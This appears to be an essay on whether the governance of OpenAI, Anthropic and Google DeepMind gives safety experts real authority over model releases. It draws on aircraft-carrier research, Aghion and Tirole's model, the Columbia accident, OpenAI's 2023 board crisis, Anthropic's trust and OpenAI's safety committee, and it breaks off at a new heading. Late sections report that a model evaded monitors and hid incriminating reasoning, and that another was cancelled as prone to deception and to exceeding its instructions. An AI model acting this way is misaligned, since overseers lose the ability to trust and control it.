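# Whether the governance of frontier AI companies can give safety experts real authority

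## Deference to expertise, and what makes authority real

Frontier AI companies, of which the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three employ specialists who study whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control, and all three have formal arrangements for weighing such dangers before they use or sell a model. These arrangements might give the specialists power over the decision or only a chance to be heard. Which of these they do is a question more about organizations than about computers, and organizational researchers were studying it long before these companies existed.

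Much of that work concerns high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. A group at Berkeley around the political scientist Todd La Porte pioneered the research, as Bourrier recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. It was partly a response to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are "normal", meaning they are bound to happen eventually. Researchers in this tradition attribute the good safety records partly to deference to expertise, the habit of passing decisions to the people who know most about a problem when trouble arises, whatever their rank.

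### Who may stop the flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), based on long stays aboard American carriers, describes a much flatter organization during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck can suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior, and under the right circumstances has a duty to. Superiors may review and criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one for being right. Sailors have this authority mainly because events on the deck move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Planning for the next day's flights is slower but also fairly collegial. Officers from different units argue and bargain, and a direct order settles things only at the rare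 impasse.

The same ship therefore runs on different rules under different conditions. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini sorted these rules into three modes. In routine work, the crew follows rank and standard procedure. When the tempo rises, authority follows skill, and a senior officer may take direction from a junior who knows the job better. In an emergency, the crew switches to a rehearsed response with roles fixed in advance, so if anything it improvises less than in busy periods. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) likewise found that on two nuclear-powered carriers, the way people reached decisions changed often and men at the lowest levels could make important ones.

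This is usually called migrating authority. The right to decide moves temporarily towards the person with the relevant knowledge, then moves back. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later made it one of five general principles for managers outside the military. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, has circulated a version of the list in which reliable systems let decisions "migrate" to those with the expertise to make them, and loosen rigid hierarchy, especially when the pace is fast.

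Deference to expertise lets experts make particular decisions without putting them permanently in charge. A sailor who halts operations on the deck does not then command the ship, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that formal rank was "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work". Deference also requires more than consultation. A captain who considers the sailor's opinion but lands the plane against that advice has not deferred to the sailor. Disagreements between the expert and the boss show whether the boss is deferring or only consulting.

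### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders formally control a board, the board controls the executives, and the executives control the divisions, yet at each step the people above often approve whatever the people below have prepared.

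Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project out of several, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose blind. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and either can raise the probability by working harder. The superior holds the formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and the recommendation doesn't matter. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she follows his advice, because on average it serves her better than doing nothing. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

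(1 − *E*)*e*.

If the superior has a 30% chance of knowing enough to decide (*E* = 0.3) and the subordinate has an 80% chance (*e* = 0.8), the subordinate's choice prevails with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, even though the subordinate has no formal power. The superior decides 30% of the time, and in the remaining 14% neither knows enough to act. If the superior studies the subject until *E* = 0.9, the probability that the subordinate's choice prevails drops to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

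Even 0.08 overstates how often the subordinate's choice would prevail, because *e* would not stay at 0.8. In the model, he puts in effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*) times his private benefit from getting his way, so the more he expects his superior to overrule him, the less effort he puts into becoming informed. If, for illustration, the cost of his effort rises with its square, *e* shrinks in proportion to (1 − *E*), from 0.8 to about 0.11, and his choice prevails roughly 1% of the time. A well-informed boss who always acts on her own view can end up with experts who have stopped gathering information.

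Aghion and Tirole use "congruence" to mean the degree to which one party's favourite project also suits the other. The higher the congruence, the less it matters who decides.

The same arithmetic works against safety experts when they hold formal authority. Suppose an outside committee, now the superior, can veto a model's release, while the company's managers run the tests, write the summary and set the launch date. With *E* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.8, the managers' choice prevails 56% of the time, even though the committee could veto it every time. If the committee members are part-timers and *E* is only 0.1, the managers' choice prevails 72% of the time. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. In a variant of their model with a deadline, the sooner the project loses its value, the more cursory the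 superior's check. The managers may also withhold information. In the model, a subordinate volunteers information that would help his superior investigate only if her preferred choice would suit him well enough.

Even an ignorant committee has one useful power, which is to refuse approval until the managers produce evidence that rules out the harmful option. The article mentions this in a footnote. It requires evidence that outsiders can check and a committee that really will say no by default. Where both hold, the burden of proof replaces a good deal of the expertise the committee would otherwise need.

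### Did the carriers have it easy?

Lessons from a flight deck may not transfer to other organizations, because safety there had few competing goals. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of American nuclear weapons and found alarming near-misses inside organizations with excellent safety records. He blamed these partly on conflicts of interest within the organizations. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, admire Sagan's collection of cases but point out that some readers will see it as evidence of luck and others as evidence that the defences worked.

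Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when flights are for training. If the weather turns bad, the ship can delay or cancel them with little consequence. In wartime the carrier has to serve the goals of a larger operation, and safe landings may stop being the first priority. Most organizations are more like the wartime carrier, because they exist to make or discover something and safety is a constraint on how they do it. Leveson and colleagues cite NASA, which before the loss of the shuttle Columbia issued its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline.

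They also note that the sailor's famous power is only a power to abort a landing, which is almost always safe when there is little traffic around the ship. It may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The closest equivalent at an AI company is holding back a model. An executive who expects a less careful rival to release one anyway will say that holding back isn't safe either, and a safety researcher may well disagree. The argument for letting even the most junior expert call a halt is much weaker when people disagree about which option is safe.

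Deference to experts also depends on how much they know. La Porte and Consolini described organizations with stable processes and nearly full technical knowledge of their own operations, and AI developers have neither. Leveson and colleagues add that operators who depart from procedure have caused accidents as well as prevented them, and that people can usually tell the two cases apart only in hindsight. They found only one organization where making safety an absolute priority had clearly worked, which was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding. In 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme through a failure of the hull. But SUBSAFE guards against a single hazard that would wreck the mission anyway, and the Navy, unlike an AI company, can't go bankrupt.

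Aircraft carriers also faced pressures that conflicted with safety. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that, of everything their group studied, flight operations had the "greatest tension" between safety and efficiency. A carrier packs in as many aircraft as it can because that makes it more useful in a fight, but the crowding makes the deck more dangerous. The researchers also followed one ship whose preparation was cut by two weeks to save money. It had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

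This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that deference to expertise can survive real pressure to perform, but the sailors who could stop a landing could not restore the missing two weeks. Looking back on the research in *Organizing for Reliability*, Karlene Roberts acknowledged that the units studied were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent the whole. Experts may make the final decisions within a job whose budget and timetable someone else has already set. In an AI company, the timetable is a large part of what safety staff would want to change.

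Some of the conflict may rest on a mistaken belief that safety work delays projects and makes them more expensive. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone, while an early emphasis on safety helped both schedule and budget. The results surprised managers. It would be optimistic to expect the same in a race to release a product, where finishing second is itself a disadvantage.

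### The pictures of Columbia

NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia is the hard case because experts were in place and raised the alarm, but it made no difference. Shortly after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off the external tank and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA case study (2011). Engineers on a Debris Assessment Team requested pictures of the wing in orbit because they could otherwise only estimate the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry and all seven astronauts died. Tim Furniss of Flight International reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the accident investigation, testified that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. Nobody knows whether pictures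 would have saved the crew.

The managers cared about the crew. *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (Spaceflight Now, 2003), which is based on transcripts of their meetings, shows that they did not believe foam could do catastrophic damage, though they had little data. This complicates the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an uninformed superior follows advice, because a superior who wrongly thinks she is informed overrules people just as readily as one who is. The refusal also kept the engineers from learning more. The burden of proof had fallen on the people who were worried. To get pictures, they had to show that the wing was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures.

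NASA had plenty of safety staff, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle programme's safety personnel "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". In its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority with "complete control" over technical requirements and all waivers. A waiver allowed the shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Graham Warwick in Flight International).

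NASA then set up such an authority in its chief engineer's office. In a status report carried by SpaceRef, the task group that checked the reforms approved of the change because it moved control of technical requirements from the shuttle programme's managers to people who were not constrained by the programme's budget and schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three such lines of authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. The experts' authority was limited, since programme managers still controlled the budget and schedule, but managers could no longer excuse themselves from a requirement.

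### The sceptic's argument

Put together, the flight deck, the model and Columbia suggest an argument against expecting much from the governance of AI companies:

1. Real authority over a decision needs the right to decide, the knowledge to decide, and protection from being overruled or replaced by those who bear the commercial cost.
2. In AI companies the commercial hierarchy, meaning the chain of command that answers for revenue, funding and competitive position, keeps at least one of these.
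3. It uses what it keeps when the stakes are high.
4. So safety experts lack real authority over the decisions where it would matter most.

The first premise is close to what the cases already show. The sailor on the deck can see what is wrong and has the right to stop a landing without fearing for their job. The Columbia engineers had no right to order the pictures, so they also lacked the knowledge. Aghion and Tirole's model assigns formal authority at the start and assumes nobody can dismiss the person who holds it, so it leaves out protection from replacement. On actual committees, somebody appoints the members and may be able to replace them.

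The second premise is an empirical claim that may be true of some arrangements and not others. OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's councils review decisions from within management.

Theory gives the third premise some support. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them and keep those with a lot of money at stake, especially where they don't trust the subordinate's preferences. They also describe a patient superior who builds a reputation for overruling people only "in important matters". If a company works this way, years of management accepting safety advice on small things are very weak evidence that it would accept advice about a release the whole business depends on. But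 this also makes the premise hard to refute, because whenever management gives way, a sceptic can reply that the stakes weren't high enough. Testing the premise requires cases in which giving way would have meant a serious loss for the company.

Defenders of the present arrangements can answer that the people running the company are sometimes experts themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, both came to the job from research. If a founder understands the danger and cares about it, deferring to expertise means deferring to the founder, and giving the decision to someone else could make it worse. Someone also has to answer for the result. Leveson and colleagues observe that strict priority for safety would mean never launching a spacecraft, so somebody must judge how much risk is acceptable, with a view of the whole system that specialists often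 lack. An expert on biological weapons, for example, may know exactly what a model can do but have no particular insight into how a competitor would respond to a six-month delay.

The point about accountability seems right, and it counts against any scheme that lets experts block things indefinitely without answering for the consequences. But the accountable executive need not hold every right. NASA's reform left programme managers in charge of the programme and took away only their power over waivers. The point about founders is weaker because it depends on who holds the post. The same person also has to raise the money, so a founder's aims may drift away from the safety staff's when a delay would cost most. Columbia's managers also had long experience of spaceflight and strong reasons to want the crew home, but these did not prevent the accident.

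## The power to choose directors: OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust

A company's directors appoint and can dismiss its chief executive, so a body that chooses the directors has some influence over everything the company does. Its influence over a particular AI model is weaker. If the safety staff think a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees, a body that can only elect directors first has to hear about the dispute. Then it must persuade the current directors, or find new ones, and wait for them to instruct or replace the chief executive. By that time the model may have been on sale for months, and most of what the body knows about it will have come from people who work for the chief executive.

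The power to choose directors can still be useful when nobody visibly uses it, because an executive who fears dismissal may behave better. Outsiders would not see that effect, so they cannot easily tell what a board's lack of visible action means. That is why people who study these companies keep going back to the time OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive.

### OpenAI, November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, whose board had full legal authority over the subsidiary that made and sold ChatGPT. The directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology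 entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no further explanation, even to staff. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group and, according to the letter, had promised jobs to anyone who followed them. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

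In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. By her account, Altman tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution.

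An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had come to a narrower conclusion two months earlier. According to the summary OpenAI published, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers thought the directors had acted within their powers but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal.

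Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had accepted most of it without checking. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

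There is little evidence that money defeated safety here, though people often tell the story that way. No safety expert had judged a model too dangerous to release, so nobody overruled such a judgement. Toner's complaint does touch on safety, and it fits the review better than it first seems to. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety checks also lose the means to oversee those checks, but the board acted because it had lost trust in him.

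The case is much stronger evidence about legal rights. No investor, employee or executive had the legal power to remove those four directors, yet three of them were gone within the week. The sceptic argues that real authority needs protection from being overruled or replaced, and OpenAI's charter gave the board as much of that protection as a charter can. But it could not stop the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them, which would have left the board with little to govern.

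How far this generalizes depends on how much of the staff's anger came from the lack of an explanation. If the directors had been able to show that Altman had hidden alarming test results, they might have kept much of the research staff on their side. That hasn't been tested, though, and they might have lost anyway because of the share sale.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) two months before the crisis. The trust was meant to address a gap in the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. As the trust's designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the law does not make directors answer to the public for how they strike that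 balance, and shareholders still elect them. The designers therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trust's trustees, who have no equity in the company, elect directors.

The trust remained in place after Anthropic completed its move to the stock market on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the share prospectus, divides the company's stock into five classes.

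| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
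| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the general vote, which the founders control in practice, fills three. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any election. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

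Anthropic's trust could elect four of the company's seven directors, but its directors were a majority only when all four seats were filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), traces who had elected each director before the offering. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the appointment of another trust director, Vas Narasimhan, to mid-April, so the trust can have had all four of its directors in place for only a few weeks before Kreps left. His seat was still empty in late October. The trust kept its right to elect a majority, but the trustees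 were slow to use it while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### How to overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, instead mentions a vote of 85% of ordinary shareholders. Both can be right, because employees can decide who fills one of the trust's seats, while the 85% vote would end the trust altogether.

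According to 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust elects someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval. If it does, the employees vote on the decision. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) likewise finds that, in the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats carries an extra approval requirement. The employees' role in this process explains why they have a class of stock that votes only on limited matters.

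The trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval and the founders can fill three, so in an open conflict between them, control of the board depends on the designated seat. If the committee objects to the trust's choice for that seat, the employees fill it. The trust is safer if the person already in the seat is on its side, since the founders can't remove them.

The nominating committee is not independent of management either. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore allows an executive to help decide when the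 staff may overrule the trust.

There is a decent argument for giving employees a vote. Trustees choose their own successors, so without some check a few mistaken people could take over one of the world's most powerful companies and answer to nobody. Anthropic's employees also know far more about its models than the trustees do, and many are safety researchers, so letting them vote is somewhat like deferring to experts. But they also own shares, as OpenAI's employees did when they defended Altman. 凤凰网 makes the same comparison and suggests that Anthropic has formalized the power that OpenAI's staff had over their board. Anthropic's employees could use that power by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

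Ending the trust is much harder. According to 凤凰网, the 85% vote to end it applies after the founders' control has lapsed, and the trust could also dissolve itself with the board's approval. A bloc with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the 85% vote. The designers regarded the trust as an experiment, so from the beginning they let very large majorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. For years outsiders didn't know how large a majority was needed, because the trust agreement was not public. Days before the prospectus appeared, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal still described the trust as opaque, in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

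An older worry was that Amazon and Google would use their large holdings to get rid of the trust. By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but all of it was Class N, which has no general vote, so that danger is gone. Companies can still have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023 because it could employ all of OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's suppliers have leverage through its spending commitments, which total roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. Their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a board that wanted to hold back a very profitable model would have to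 find the money for those bills.

### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic's original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the trustees as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The trustees' backgrounds clearly show the last three. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported the October appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant.

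Stubbs probably comes closest to technical expertise on dangerous technology, but none of the four made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did make his name in the field, as one of the best-known researchers on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He left the trust in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

The directors elected by the trust have much the same profile. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later a White House official, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. None of the seven trustees and trust-elected directors is an AI safety researcher. Dario Amodei has the strongest record in AI safety research of anyone on the board, and the other directors are supposed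 to supervise him.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems accurate, though it is not obviously a fault. The trustees' main job is to choose people, and a former central banker may be a good judge of who will stand up to a chief executive. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies routinely spend years proving that a product is safe before they sell it. A board of specialists could also be naive about money or politics, and so easier to outmanoeuvre.

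If Anthropic's safety staff and its chief executive disagreed about what a test result meant, the directors would have to decide whom to believe, and the trustees would have to decide whether the directors were right. Neither group would know enough to do this on its own. They could hire advisers or demand more evidence before agreeing to anything, but only if they knew about the dispute.

The trust does better on independence than on expertise. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect new trustees by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms, and need only give the nominating committee advance notice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, nevertheless called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the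 mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### What the trust can do about a model

Anthropic's trustees have very little direct power over how the company is run. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Anthropic describes their role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring executives to let the board, let alone the trust, decide whether to release a dangerous model.

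Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably to give the trustees time to act through their directors. Francis may have had this in mind when writing that the trust could block important decisions. But a right to be notified doesn't include the power to block a decision, and selling an ordinary product is different from transferring the model itself.

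Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, involves the trustees more directly in the company's decisions. The policy requires Anthropic to write risk reports on its models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that competitors are taking similar risks, the trust must approve the report. The trust also approves the reports' outside reviewers and can request reviews.

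The rule about competitors is sensible. "Someone less careful will do it anyway" is the most convenient argument for an AI company under commercial pressure, but it is sometimes true, so there is good reason to have people without shares in the company judge it. They don't need to be experts on biological weapons to ask how management knows what a rival is about to do. But management drafts the report, and if it leaves competitors out, it doesn't need the trust's approval on this ground. An executive who expected the trustees to object would have a reason to argue instead that the model was safe enough on its own merits.

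So far, the trust is known only to have advised on decisions about models. The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Mythos, a model first made available only to selected organizations. Limiting the release cost Anthropic some sales, so the episode is some evidence that the trust has real authority. It would be stronger evidence if the trustees had wanted the limits and management had not, but no public account describes such a disagreement.

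## The power to halt a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can do more than give advice or choose directors. It can veto a particular decision, and its members don't report to the chief executive. A chief executive can ignore advice, and working through the directors is slow, but the holder of a veto only has to refuse. The committee's power is like that of the sailor who can suspend flight operations, although its members are part-time directors far removed from the daily work. The veto doesn't let the committee set the research budget or decide what the company builds next.

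### From advice to a veto

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, just after the two leaders of its Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, a problem that a veto over releases would not have helped with. He also accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

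At first the committee could only make recommendations to the board. ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* reports that it was led by the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* lists the company's chief scientist and head of security among the other members. Altman therefore helped review the safety practices of the company he ran, for a board he sat on.

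In September 2024, after a 90-day review, Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, alongside D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording did not make clear whether the four could act without the rest of the board, which still included Altman.

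### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the stock and the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets, agreed not to object in return for commitments detailed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's version also puts safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to the State AG Report.

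Directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide for themselves how to balance profit and purpose, as The Fletcher School notes. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted that this rule covers everything SSC members do in that role.

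The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Without the power to overrule those thresholds, the committee could only check whether managers had followed their own rules. The chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

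Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The bigger change is that OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before any material change to those powers, and it can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. But the attorney general has no express right to refuse a change to the committee's powers.

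The mission-only rule may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's mission statement no longer includes the word "safely", and Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. A director determined to release a risky model can't argue that shareholders need the money, but can usually find a sincere argument based on the mission, such as that the model will cure diseases or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful rival.

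### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is its policy for judging whether it has adequate safeguards against a model's dangerous capabilities. If a capability reaches the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have them during development.

The process starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from several parts of the company. They judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then send a recommendation to the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone standing in for him, accepts or rejects it. The SSC oversees that decision and can intervene, as Stokel-Walker also describes. The company's specialists can therefore only recommend, and any formal power to overrule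 Altman belongs to the committee's directors.

Outsiders can't tell how strong that power is in practice, because OpenAI has not published the contract behind it. An "approval right" suggests that a release needs the committee's consent, while a right to intervene suggests that it goes ahead unless the committee objects. Managers would have to produce convincing evidence to get consent, but under a right to intervene, a release could go ahead because the committee's four busy members hadn't examined it closely.

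The hardest case so far has been GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might be its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released Astra on 3 September, limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to selected users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and that in some tests it could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

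Neither announcement mentions the SSC, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did. It may have demanded half of those safeguards, or it may have read a summary and raised no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026) also found that the *Preparedness Framework* left the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, which OpenAI hadn't published when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Managers were choosing and grading the safeguards without a published standard, which is when an outside veto is most valuable.

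### Two delays and a cancelled model

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said that managers had not pushed back.

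This is the best evidence that the veto works, but it's thin. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Managers may have raised no objection because they accept the committee's authority, or because the delays were too short to matter. A two-month delay just before a major launch would seriously weaken the sceptic's argument, but two delays of a few days would not.

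The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. The committee puts the burden of proof on managers by holding up its final review until it has seen the evidence.

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of a safety finding. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Cancelling a product costs money, so this is evidence against the claim that commercial managers always win when it matters. The evidence is a little weaker because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and could still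 sell it.

The decision is also not known to have involved the veto. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. On the public evidence, OpenAI's managers listened to their own safety staff, which is a kind of deference to expertise, but one the managers can end whenever they want.

### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

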